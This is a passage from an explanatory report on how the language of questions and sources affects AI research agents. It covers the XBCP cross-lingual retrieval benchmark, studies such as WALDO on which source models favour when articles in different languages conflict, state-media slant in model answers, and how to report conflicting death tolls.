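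Language had no such effect when Żatuchin asked about project management software. ChatGPT named no domestic supplier in any country or language, although Germany and Estonia both have some. Żatuchin suggests that accounting is different because national tax rules apply to it. But with only one question per product, the wording or the fame of the brands could explain the difference equally well. Rudzki found that a German question about software companies produced no German ones, which may be another case where asking in the local language is not enough.

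The experiment also can't show whether language affected the searches or only the recommendations. The answers on the website came without citations, so ChatGPT may have relied on what it learned in training rather than on a search. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how brands appear in AI answers, and so has a commercial interest in the finding that the test language matters.

News questions usually name a place, which should make the user's location less important. An analyst in London who asks about school closures in Kurigram is unlikely to get results about London. But if the analyst asks in English, the agent may still rely on international sources. Żatuchin's results also matter for anyone testing agents through an API, because an API request carries no user location unless the tester supplies one. When Żatuchin asked about accounting software in English through an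 API, he got an American answer, while the same question on the website sometimes brought up Fiken when asked from Oslo and Lexware when asked from Berlin.

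## The same evidence in twelve languages: a controlled test of research agents

An agent can miss a Bengali notice because it never searched in Bengali, because the retriever ranked the notice badly, or because the agent misread it. These failures are hard to tell apart on the live web. Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus (XBCP), which Lu and colleagues released in June 2026, makes them easier to distinguish by keeping the questions in English and translating the documents needed to answer them. With the best retriever, the strongest agent tested answered 64.7% of the questions correctly when the documents were in English, and 48.8% or 42.3% when they were translated, depending on how the languages were assigned.

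### The English benchmark behind it

XBCP is a modified version of BrowseComp-Plus, which Chen and colleagues built from 830 of OpenAI's BrowseComp questions. The answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. For one question, an agent has to name a publication from before June 2023 about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who has a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making*, and to find it, an agent has to connect the publication with pages about its authors.

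Most documents in the benchmark's fixed collection are distractors, pages on similar subjects that don't answer the question. To collect them, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and saved pages that Google returned for each. The average question has about 76 distractors.

Replacing BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong dense retriever, raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 15.5% to 36.1%. In an oracle condition, where the agent receives all the needed documents instead of searching for them, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it searched with the same dense retriever. Some models can answer a few questions from memory, though. GPT-5 got 26.2% right with no documents, possibly because its training included the benchmark.

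### Translating the documents

Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate the documents needed to answer the questions into eleven languages besides English: Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. In the one-language version, all of a question's documents are in the same language, and each language has 69 or 70 questions. In the spread version, each document's language is random, so a question with six documents would typically have them in about five languages. Each language has 420 documents in this version.

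Human experts compared 200 translations in each language with the English originals and rated their accuracy on a five-point scale. Average ratings ranged from 4.10 for Zulu to 4.89 for Portuguese, so most translations should still contain the facts an agent needs.

The researchers tested four open-weight agents: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table shows their percentage scores with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which gave DeepSeek its best results.

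| Agent | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, spread | Accuracy, one language | Recall, original | Recall, spread | Recall, one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9 | 12.1 | 11.9 | 42.9 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 48.2 | 29.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3.6 | 38.6 | 18.2 | 18.0 | 43.1 | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7 | 48.8 | 42.3 | 72.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 |

Every agent lost between 16 and 23 points of accuracy, but the weaker ones started with lower scores. DeepSeek kept at least 65% of its original accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B kept only about 36%. Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model that Alibaba trained for long searches, dropped from 39.6% to about 25% or 26%. It did better on translated documents than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about four times its size, so training for search may help.

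The one-language averages understate the loss because 70 of the 830 questions kept their English documents. DeepSeek answered 71.4% of those 70 correctly but only 39.6% of the other 760. All four agents did at least as well on the 70 as on the full original test, which suggests that the translations caused the drop and not some other change to the collection.

DeepSeek did better when a question's documents were spread over several languages than when they were all in one. With several languages, a question with six documents has about a 41% chance of keeping at least one in English (1 − (11/12)⁶), and one readable page may be enough to guide the next search. A question whose documents are all in Zulu has no English page to help. However, the other three agents scored about the same on both versions, so this may not be the full explanation.

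### More searches, worse confidence and worse citations

The agents searched more after translation but didn't make up the loss. DeepSeek's average rose from 28.5 searches per question to 33.1 in the spread version and 34.9 in the one-language version.

The agents' stated confidence also became less reliable. Calibration error measures the gap between an agent's stated confidence and its accuracy. If an agent gives 70% confidence for a group of answers and only half are right, it is off by 20 points. DeepSeek's calibration error rose from 11.9% to 17.0% and 19.4% in the two versions, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 42.5% to more than 57% in both. A user who relied on an agent's confidence to decide which answers to check would miss more errors.

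Citation precision is the share of cited documents that are on the list of needed documents. For DeepSeek, it fell from 85.8% to 79.6% in the spread version and 70.8% in the one-language version. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell from 50.9% to about 25% in both versions.

Lu and colleagues examined the answers in which GPT-OSS-120B cited documents but none of the needed ones. In the one-language version, its searches had found no needed document in 66.1% of these cases, and it cited English distractors instead. In the other cases, it had found at least one needed document but cited something else. With the first kind of error, the analyst asking about schools in Kurigram could get a citation to an English article about the flood that doesn't cover the schools.

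### The choice of retriever matters more after translation

BM25 lost most of its usefulness, as expected of a method that matches words. With BM25, DeepSeek's recall dropped from 51.1% to about 18%, and its accuracy from 45.1% to about 18%.

Multilingual training does not guarantee good results either. Lu and colleagues also tested multilingual-e5-large, a dense retriever trained on many languages. With GPT-OSS-20B, its recall fell from 24.3% to under 5% when the documents were translated, slightly below BM25's recall on the same documents. Arctic-Embed-L-2.0, another multilingual retriever, still reached about 20%. Someone who chose between the two only by which languages they support could end up with the one that finds about a quarter as many translated documents.

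A likely reason is that some retrievers favour documents in the language of the query. *SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on passages available in 14 languages. In its example of an English query, ten of the top 14 results from multilingual-e5-large were irrelevant English passages, although the right passage existed in all 14 languages. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) found that the same retriever's preference for the query language was almost as strong as BM25's.

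### The distractors stayed in English

This preference matters a great deal in XBCP because Lu and colleagues translated only the needed documents. Their analysis of wrong citations describes the distractors as English. Given an English query, a retriever therefore had to find a few translated documents among roughly 95,000 English ones. A retriever that slightly favors English pages will rank the needed documents lower, even if it represents their meaning fairly well.

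An experiment by Jang and colleagues helps to estimate how much this affected each retriever. They took pairs of English passages and their translations and calculated the average difference between the two lists of numbers that the retriever produced:

V = (1/N) × Σ (tᵢ − eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the list for English passage i, tᵢ is the list for its translation, and N is the number of pairs. V represents the part of a document's position that comes from its language rather than its meaning. The researchers calculated V separately for each language and subtracted some or all of it from every document in that language before searching.

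On one set of questions, this raised the share of relevant non-English documents that multilingual-e5-large returned in its top 20 results from 38.0% to 65.4%. The share barely changed for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, from 65.0% to 65.1%. That model is a smaller version of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best retriever in XBCP. The English distractors could therefore explain much of the sharp drop in multilingual-e5-large's performance, but probably less of the drop with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

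Experiments with Arabic and English documents support this explanation. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) describes a system that returned ten passages in each language, so Arabic and English passages no longer competed for places. Retrieval accuracy rose by about 20% with a multilingual E5 retriever but by 3–5% with another, BGE-M3. Many systems also use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the search results. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that rerankers also favour English and the language of the query.

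English distractors are fairly realistic, since someone who searches the web in English for news from Kurigram will also find far more English pages than Bengali ones. But the real web also contains thousands of other Bengali notices, some from the same office about different schools. XBCP has no distractors in languages other than English. Every Yoruba document, for example, is needed for some question, so an agent that searched in Yoruba would have only about 400 documents to choose from. Translating the distractors too would remove both the advantage for English and this shortcut, and the overall effect on scores is hard to predict.

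### Finding the documents and using them

The oracle condition shows how well an agent can use translated documents when it doesn't have to find them. Lu and colleagues ran it with three of the four agents.

| Agent | Documents supplied, original | Documents supplied, spread | Documents supplied, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
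| Qwen3.6 | 93.9% | 90.0% | 89.2% |

Qwen3.6 lost fewer than 5 points from translation when it had the documents, compared with about 20 when it had to search. One way to divide the loss is to treat accuracy with search as a product:

accuracy with search = accuracy with documents supplied × finding factor

Qwen3.6's finding factor is 0.41 (38.6/93.9) on the original documents and 0.20 (18.0/89.2) in the one-language version. Translation cut its success in finding evidence by about half, but its success in using the evidence by only 5%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the losses are 58% and 14%. Finding the documents is the larger problem for both agents, but GPT-OSS-20B, the weaker one, also has real trouble using them.

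This calculation probably overstates the role of search. In the oracle condition, every document is useful, so the agent doesn't have to choose among them. When searching, the agent has to recognise a useful page from a short preview in Wolof and find the name for its next query there. If it misreads the preview, the next search fails, and the calculation counts the misreading as a failure to find evidence.

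A 512-token preview may also cover less of a document in a low-resource language such as Yoruba than in English, because language models often split words in such languages into more tokens.

There is no oracle result for DeepSeek, but its results with different retrievers allow a rough comparison. With BM25 on the original documents, its recall was 51.1% and its accuracy was 45.1%. With the dense retriever in the one-language version, its recall was slightly higher, at 53.8%, and its accuracy slightly lower, at 42.3%. This suggests that DeepSeek answered nearly as well in other languages as in English when it found about the same share of the evidence, though the two retrievers may have found different documents.

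Errors in GPT-5.4's translations could explain some of the difficulty in using the documents, but a study that used professional human translations also found that models scored lower in other languages than in English. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tested five models on the same passages in English and other languages, always asking for answers in English. On the more demanding questions, scores averaged over 16 languages were about 17% lower than in English. The scores measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, so the 17% isn't directly comparable with the accuracy figures in XBCP.

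### Low-resource languages and the puzzle of Japanese

The next table gives the results for each language in the one-language version, again with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. All figures are percentages.

| Language | Qwen3.6 recall | Qwen3.6 accuracy with search | Qwen3.6 accuracy with documents supplied | DeepSeek accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 | 42.9 | 92.9 | 71.4 |
| German | 37.0 | 27.5 | 94.2 | 58.0 |
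| French | 35.2 | 26.1 | 97.1 | 50.7 |
| Portuguese | 29.4 | 23.2 | 95.7 | 56.5 |
| Spanish | 39.9 | 21.7 | 89.9 | 42.0 |
| Chinese | 27.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 51.4 |
| Korean | 17.7 | 10.1 | 85.5 | 42.0 |
| Japanese | 12.3 | 4.4 | 73.9 | 20.3 |
| Swahili | 23.7 | 17.4 | 89.9 | 34.8 |
| Wolof | 20.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 31.9 |
| Yoruba | 15.4 | 7.3 | 94.2 | 24.6 |
| Zulu | 12.4 | 4.4 | 78.3 | 23.2 |

When it had to search, Qwen3.6 answered an average of 10.9% of questions correctly in the four low-resource languages, compared with 18.4% in the seven high-resource ones other than English. When it received the documents, the averages were much closer, at 87.3% and 89.7%. In Yoruba, it answered 94.2% of the questions correctly with the documents and only 7.3% when it had to search. An agent could therefore be able to use a Yoruba newspaper but almost never find it.

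A stronger agent doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. DeepSeek's figures work out to 45.9% for high-resource languages and 28.6% for low-resource ones, a larger gap in percentage points than Qwen3.6's.

Small differences in the table mean little, because a single question is worth about 1.4 points. Each language also has its own set of questions, and some sets may be harder than others. French and German could easily swap ranks if different questions were drawn.

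The shortfall in Japanese is too large to dismiss in this way. Although Japanese has far more text online than Swahili or Wolof, every agent using the best retriever was least accurate in Japanese, with two doing equally badly in Zulu. All three agents that received the documents also did worst in Japanese. GPT-OSS-20B answered only 40 of the 69 questions correctly, compared with about 62 at its average rate in English. An unlucky draw of hard questions is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

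Overall translation quality doesn't explain the result. The experts gave the Japanese translations an average accuracy of 4.44, below Chinese (4.82) but above Yoruba (4.12), yet Qwen3.6 did much better with the Yoruba documents than with the Japanese ones.

The treatment of names may be a better explanation. Lu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to translate proper nouns too, and Japanese normally writes foreign names in a script based on sound, in which the English surnames Lyle and Ryle become identical. An agent has to work out the original spelling before it can search for the person in English or give the right answer. BM25's results fit this explanation, since word matching depends heavily on names. With DeepSeek, its recall was 24.8% in Yoruba and 21.7% in German, which use the Latin alphabet, but 6.2% in Japanese, 3.4% in Chinese and 0.7% in Korean.

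The writing system can't be the only cause, because Qwen3.6 did well with the Chinese documents when it received them. da Silva and Eicher also found no clear link between non-Latin scripts and poor comprehension. If names are the main problem, Japanese news about Japanese people might be easier for agents than these results imply, because the agent wouldn't have to recover an English spelling from a Japanese one. But an English query would still have to match a name written in Japanese characters.

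### Instructions in the same language made things worse

To test whether switching between languages confused the agents, Lu and colleagues put the question and instructions into the language of the documents and supplied all the evidence. Accuracy dropped further, from 77.6% to 71.7% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 85.3% to 79.9% for GPT-OSS-120B. Both agents apparently follow instructions better in English, although awkward translations of the questions could also have contributed to the drop.

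These results don't necessarily contradict the evidence that people get more local sources when they ask in the local language. The agent in XBCP already had the documents, so the language of the question could only affect how it used them. The Kurigram analyst may do best by asking in English and telling the agent to search in Bengali, though XBCP didn't test that combination.

### Two attempts to recover the loss

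The first attempt, based on *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), gave the retriever more information about what the agent was looking for. Agents write out their reasoning before a search but send the retriever only a short query. In the paper's example, an agent looking for a composer searches for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and an ordinary retriever treats this as a search for video game studios. The agent's reasoning specifies a musician who has won a Grammy and probably works in progressive house. *AgentIR* trains a retriever to use the reasoning as well as the query. With the search model Tongyi-DeepResearch, accuracy on the original English benchmark rose from 48.7% to 66.3%.

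Lu and colleagues tried a cheaper version, which simply added GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning to its query without training the retriever.

| Documents | Query only | Query and reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.9% | 36.1% | 3.3 |
| Spread | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.1 |
| One language | 11.9% | 14.6% | 2.7 |

Recall also rose by about 3 points on the translated documents, and the number of searches fell slightly. The accuracy gains are smaller in points after translation but larger as a share of the starting accuracy. They amount to only 17 and 22 extra correct answers out of 830, and chance could produce differences that small between two single runs. A retriever trained like AgentIR's might do better, but Lu and colleagues didn't test one on the translated documents.

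The second attempt was to increase the agent's reasoning effort. GPT-OSS-20B has low, medium and high settings, and the higher ones also lead it to search more.

| Effort | Searches, original | Accuracy, original | Searches, one language | Accuracy, one language | Recall, one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.1 | 15.2% | 2.0 | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| Medium | 13.2 | 32.9% | 14.2 | 11.9% | 24.0% |
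| High | 26.3 | 36.0% | 28.7 | 15.2% | 33.4% |

High effort tripled the agent's accuracy on the one-language documents, but only to the level it reached on the English originals with low effort. Its accuracy on the spread version was almost the same, at 15.3%. Matching the low-effort English score took about 14 times as many searches.

The agent found only 18.2% of the evidence at low effort on the original documents. At high effort on translated ones, it found about a third but answered no more questions correctly. Extra searching therefore seems to have recovered some of the missing documents without making this agent much better at using them. These experiments don't show what would happen if the agent had to search in the documents' language, as a query pack could require.

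### How far the results apply

The French or Zulu version of a page has the same facts as the English original, whereas local sources such as district notices matter because they have facts that no English page reports. XBCP can estimate how much harder a fact is to find and use in another language, but it can't show how many facts an agent would miss by ignoring local sources. It also includes no South Asian languages, so the results for Bengali could be quite different.

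XBCP assigns languages at random, which removes a clue that agents would have in real research. An agent researching a real event in West Bengal could guess that Bengali sources would be useful, but in XBCP a question about West Bengal might need documents in Korean, with nothing in the question to suggest it. XBCP may therefore overstate the loss for agents that choose their search languages well. In another way it is probably too easy, because machine translations are likely to follow the structure of the English originals more closely than text by local writers would.

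Lu and colleagues ran each combination of agent, retriever and document collection only once. A drop of 16 points or more over 830 questions is far too large to be due to chance, but repeated runs would help establish the smaller differences between agents and between the two translated versions.

Software and settings can also change the scores considerably. In the English benchmark's leaderboard data, hosted by the open-source search project Tevatron, GPT-OSS-120B at high effort is listed with the same retriever at 44.1% in August 2025 and 57.0% in December. This should affect XBCP's comparisons less, because each agent used the same settings for every collection.

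The largest gap in the evidence is that XBCP's results leave out the leading closed models. GPT-5, now more than a year old, reached 70.1% on the English benchmark with the same retriever, above DeepSeek's 64.7%. DeepSeek kept a larger share of its accuracy after translation than the weaker agents did, so the best current models might keep even more. But they would still depend on the retriever to find the documents. Lu and colleagues have published their translated documents, so developers of closed models could run the same test.

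## When sources in different languages disagree

Lu and colleagues' agents failed to find many translated documents. An agent that does find both an English article and a Bengali notice still has to choose between them if they disagree. Suppose an English news report gives the number of closed schools in Kurigram as 25, while the district's notice lists 40. The number the agent gives the analyst will probably depend on the language of the question.

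### A test that changes only the question's language

In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, then asked the same question in both languages. Their benchmark, WALDO, has 11,888 such pairs of questions.

The researchers started from Wikipedia edits made in those five languages since January 2020. They kept only the edits that added a fact still missing from the English article, about 0.3% of the total. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, wrote the questions and answers.

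WALDO uses each fact in two ways. In a knowledge gap, the English article lacks the fact. In a knowledge conflict, GPT-5.6 Terra has inserted a false version of it into the English article. For example, a Chinese article places a Scottish train derailment in Stonehaven, while the altered English article places it near Inverness.

To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers tested each one only on facts dated after its training data ended, and only on questions it got wrong without the articles. This left 968 article pairs for GPT-5.5 and 5,129 for GPT-4o, with the other models in between. The researchers randomized the order of the articles in each pair.

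The preference gap is the difference between two percentages:

Δ = A(other language) − A(English)

A is the share of answers that give the original fact, which appears only in the non-English article. If the language of the question made no difference, Δ would be zero. The table shows A for each model, averaged over the five languages.

| Model | Gap, asked in the other language | Gap, asked in English | Conflict, asked in the other language | Conflict, asked in English |
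|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 94.0% | 78.1% | 82.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 86.4% | 74.3% | 68.8% | 16.0% |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 70.2% | 52.0% | 63.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.8% | 92.3% | 69.5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.8% | 95.3% | 80.0% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.0% | 96.0% | 75.6% | 27.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 81.7% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 89.5% | 21.2% |

When the English article lacked the fact, the five larger models nearly always took it from the other article, whichever language the question was in. The three small models scored 12 to 18 points lower when the question was in English. The paper groups the five larger models as closed-source, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights are public.

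Conflicts produced much larger differences, averaging 55.7 points across the eight models. GPT-5.5 gave the original fact in 89.5% of its answers when asked in the other language, but in 21.2% when asked in English. It had the widest gap of the five larger models, so the problem doesn't seem to be disappearing as models improve.

For Bengali, GPT-5.5 gave the original fact in 99.3% of its answers to English questions when the English article lacked it, but in only 19.8% when the English article contradicted it. An analyst who asks in English about Kurigram could get the right list of schools even if it appears only in the Bengali notice. But a single English report with a different number could be enough to keep the notice's information out of the answer.

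### Ruling out other explanations

The original fact was always in the non-English article, which might have made that article more convincing regardless of the question's language. The researchers therefore swapped the two versions of each fact. The preference reversed, as expected if models favor the article in the question's language. GPT-5.5 now gave the original fact, which was in the English article, in 76.5% of its answers to English questions and 20.4% of its answers to non-English questions. When both articles contained the same fact, the larger models answered almost equally well in both languages.

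Adding more documents didn't help either. For 100 questions, the researchers added two web pages in each language to the original pair of articles. When the sources conflicted, GPT-5.5 gave the original fact 84.9% of the time if asked in the other language and 16.8% if asked in English.

In further tests on the three small models, neither the length nor the order of the articles reliably explained the preference. The preference was also no weaker for facts tied to the other language's own region or culture, so these models apparently gave a Bengali article no more weight on Bangladesh than on other subjects.

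WALDO is better evidence of which account a model picks than of whether it would report a disagreement. The researchers told the models to answer in one sentence and cite only the most relevant document, which left little room to report both versions. They also turned off the models' reasoning where possible. An agent writing a longer report might notice more conflicts.

### Training models to give the same answer

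Ki, Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the three small models. The first was to switch off some of the attention heads, the components that let a model draw on other parts of its input. They identified heads that favoured the original answer when the question was in the other language and the false answer when it was in English. Switching off the eight heads most strongly associated with this pattern narrowed the preference gap by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.1 points for eight random heads.

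The second remedy trained a small set of additional weights and left the original model unchanged. It used a score S, the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer after reading the question and both articles. A higher S means that the model considers the answer more likely. Training minimised

L = S(false answer, English question) − S(original answer, other-language question) − λ × S(original answer, English question)

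Lowering L makes the false answer less likely and the original answer more likely in both languages. The number λ sets the weight of the last term. The researchers also limited the combined size of the first two terms to keep training stable.

| Model | Preference gap before training | Preference gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Qwen-3 8B | 59.0 points | 1.4 points |
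| Aya-Expanse 8B | 58.8 points | 0.9 points |

Llama's gap fell by 61.5 percentage points, or about 98% of its original size. This is the reduction given as 61.5% in the paper's summary. The starting gaps are larger than average for two of the models because this experiment used only conflicts in which a model had shown the preference. Llama gave the original fact in 84.0% of its answers to English questions, up from 15.7%.

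These results show that training can make answers consistent across languages, but not that it makes models better at judging evidence. The training required known right answers, which nobody can supply for a new flood or battle. In the main experiment, the right answer was always in the non-English article, so a model could do well by learning to favor that article.

The remedy also worked when the researchers reversed the roles of the articles. If they retrained the models for that test, the models could have learned to trust English instead. Otherwise, the models may have learned to recognise something about the planted facts. Neither lesson would help much when two honest reports disagree.

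### Preferring English and preferring the question's language

If a model asked in English follows the English source, it may favour English in general, or it may favour whatever language the question is in. Asking in Bengali would steer the model towards Bengali sources only in the second case.

In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) tested whether a document's language affects whether models cite it. They took 270 questions from a Reddit forum, each with a few English documents, and had OpenAI's o3 write answers with citations. After checking the citations, they kept 792 sentences. They gave each sentence, with its question and documents, to six open-weight models and checked whether each model's next token was the number of the correct document. They varied only the language of that document, machine-translating it into one of eight languages.

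Every model was most accurate when the right document was in English. Gemma-3 27B's accuracy fell from 86.2% in English to 79.0% in French and 74.0% in Swahili. Qwen-3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.6% in English to 48.4% in French and 30.4% in Swahili. Across the six models, the average drop was about 8 points for Spanish, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. The drop was largest when the right document was in the middle of the list.

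Since the questions were in English, these drops could reflect either preference, so the researchers also translated the questions. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the right document was in the question's language and the others were in English. The question's language therefore matters too, although many of the differences were small.

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues also tested whether a passage's language could outweigh its relevance. They gave models one relevant and one irrelevant passage for each of 231 questions, then translated only the relevant one. Accuracy fell in 41 of the 48 combinations. In one case, a Korean passage gave the length of Ethiopia's Omo River as 760 km, but the model cited an English passage about the river's tributaries.

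Most models still chose the relevant passage nearly every time, so the paper's conclusion that models frequently cite irrelevant English documents is too strong for most of these results. Gemma's accuracy fell from 94.4% to an average of 89.6%, and Llama-3.3 70B's from 97.4% to 94.7%. The largest drop was Aya 23's in Swahili, from 73.6% to 56.7%. The test also gave models a finished sentence and asked only for its citation, so it is a better measure of which source they credit than of which account they would treat as true.

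### Conflicting facts in the news

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 12 models on collections of news articles in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Each collection mixed two languages, and the collections ranged from about 1,000 to 25,000 words. The researchers planted contradictory sentences in two articles. One might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, and the other John Ashwren. They then swapped the languages of those two articles and asked again. If the model's answer switched from one name to the other, it had chosen its answer by language.

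They write that language was decisive in fewer than 10% of cases, but they seem to have divided the count for one pair of languages by the total for all ten pairs. Each pair has 120 comparisons, from 24 sets of articles and five question languages. In the longest collections, GPT-5-mini followed the language in 97 of the 120 English-Russian comparisons (81%). Across all ten pairs, the share ranged from 10% for the Chinese model Yi-1.5 to 54% for GPT-5.2. Some of these switches may be random, but random switching wouldn't favour one language as consistently as GPT-5.2 did.

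The next table shows how often GPT-5.2 chose information in each language over information in one of the others, counting only the comparisons in which it followed the language.

| Language of the information | Question in the same language | Question in another language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 87–90% |
| German | 82% | 48–68% |
| Turkish | 70% | 20–28% |
| Chinese | 69% | 20–33% |
| Russian | 67% | 9–20% |

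GPT-5.2 favored sources in each language more when the question was in that language, but it favored English sources whatever the question's language. GPT-5-nano, from the same company, preferred Turkish and Chinese sources to English ones. The most consistent result across the 12 models was a bias against Russian sources. Poor reading of Russian doesn't explain this bias, because the models could find facts in collections that were entirely in Russian.

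All three studies find a preference for sources in the question's language. The evidence for a separate preference for English is mixed. When articles conflicted in WALDO, GPT-4o cited the one in the question's language 82.9% of the time for English questions and 62.3% for the others, which suggests a preference for English. GPT-5.5 leaned slightly the other way, at 80.3% for English questions and 89.9% for the others.

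The choice of material may explain why GPT-5.2 favoured English so strongly. Östling and Kurfalı used articles originally written in English and gave the invented people English-sounding names, while WALDO's facts came from articles written in the other language. News from Kurigram is more like WALDO's material in this respect, so asking in Bengali would probably make an agent more likely to follow the Bengali notice.

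### Models seldom mention the disagreement

A biased choice between sources would do less harm if the agent told the user about it. When articles in two languages contradicted each other, GPT-5.2 gave only one name in all 2,400 of its answers from the shortest collections. With the longest collections, it gave both names 13 times. The results were similar when all the articles were in one language, so the failure to mention contradictions isn't specific to multilingual research.

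This is partly because the prompt told models to answer with only the person's full name. When Östling and Kurfalı removed that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 37% of its answers from the shortest collections (1,113 of 3,000). GPT-5-nano did so in 12% of its answers from the shortest collections and 0.4% from the longest.

The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting. They cite earlier work in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions when they reasoned at length and looked specifically for them. An analyst should therefore ask the agent to look for conflicting accounts, but can't assume it will find them all.

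### When the local-language source is state-controlled

An agent that favours local-language sources could end up repeating government propaganda. In Carragher's audit, state-controlled outlets received a larger share of citations when questions were asked in the national language.

State media can influence an answer even if the agent never cites it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. Waight and colleagues attribute this difference to training data. They found Chinese state-coordinated media in collections of training text, and further training on it made models more favourable to the Chinese government, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*.

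Other studies found the same pattern. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), all 11 models were more pro-China in Mandarin than in English, including those built outside China. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts had framing that matched the Chinese state's position, compared with 5.85% of answers to English prompts. The models refused slightly less often in Chinese, so a user would see a normal answer with a different slant.

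The problem extends beyond China. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* compared countries and found that models prompted in the languages of countries with less media freedom were more favourable to those countries' governments. This is only a correlation, but if the link is causal, asking in the local language is riskiest where the press is least free. Foreign reporters often have trouble working in the same places.

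This evidence is a stronger reason to avoid asking in the local language than to avoid searching in it. An analyst could ask in English and have the agent search in Chinese, which might avoid some of the slant from training. But WALDO suggests that this would introduce another bias, because the agent would follow the English source whenever English and Chinese sources disagreed.

Excluding state media altogether would also lose useful information. A government newspaper may be the best source for the text of a new decree, but a poor one for finding out whether soldiers shot civilians. An outlet's language is a bad guide to its independence, because some state outlets publish in English and some independent journalists write in Russian. A model that discounts everything in Russian discounts those journalists too. An agent needs to check who owns each outlet and who supplied its information.

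### Reporting two different death tolls

In a hypothetical example, soldiers raid a village at night. An English-language report gives a death toll of nine, while a weekly newspaper in the local language gives 14. An agent that relies on sources in the language of the question would answer nine when asked in English and 14 when asked in the local language. Before writing an answer, the agent should record what each number covers.

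| | English-language report | Local-language weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 9 | 14 |
| Who counted | An army spokesman | A reporter, using a hospital list and interviews with families |
| When | The morning after the raid | Three days later |
| Deaths in hospital | None | 3 |
| Who died | All militants | 9 militants and 5 villagers |
| Reason for caution | The army carried out the raid | The owner supports an opposition party |

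Here the state's version is in the English source. Three of the five extra deaths happened in hospital after the army had given its figure, so they don't contradict it. Without those three, the weekly reports 11 deaths and the army nine. The sources disagree about two deaths and about whether any of the dead were villagers.

A good answer might read:

> On the morning after the raid, the army reported nine deaths and described all the dead as militants. Three days later, a local weekly listed 14 deaths, including three in hospital, and identified five of the dead as villagers. The later hospital deaths explain only part of the difference. I found no independent count.

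The agent shouldn't average the two figures, because neither source reported 11.5 deaths. "Between nine and 14" would be better, but it would leave out the later hospital deaths and the dispute over villagers. It would also suggest that the true number is in that range, though both counts could be too low. Disagreements like this are probably common, since Weidmann found that news-based casualty figures often differed from military records.

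The agent should check whether any further reports merely repeat the army's statement before treating them as confirmation. A separately compiled record, such as a hospital register or a list of burials, would be stronger evidence.

The answer should be the same in both languages. An analyst can check this by asking the question once in each language and comparing the death tolls and sources. A difference would reveal a conflict that the agent had left out, though matching answers wouldn't prove that none existed. If the results go into a database, it should have separate fields for each count, its source and its date. Otherwise, if there is room for only one death toll, the agent would have to discard the other.

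## Disease outbreaks: monitoring built on local-language reports

Health agencies have long had to decide what to do with unconfirmed reports in languages that most of their staff can't read. A provincial newspaper's report of a few deaths may be the first sign of an epidemic or nothing unusual. Since the 1990s, several monitoring systems have run the same searches for such reports around the clock, in many languages, and passed the results to people who check them. Their records are some of the best evidence of how much warning local-language reports can give and how that warning can go unused.

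### How the systems collect reports

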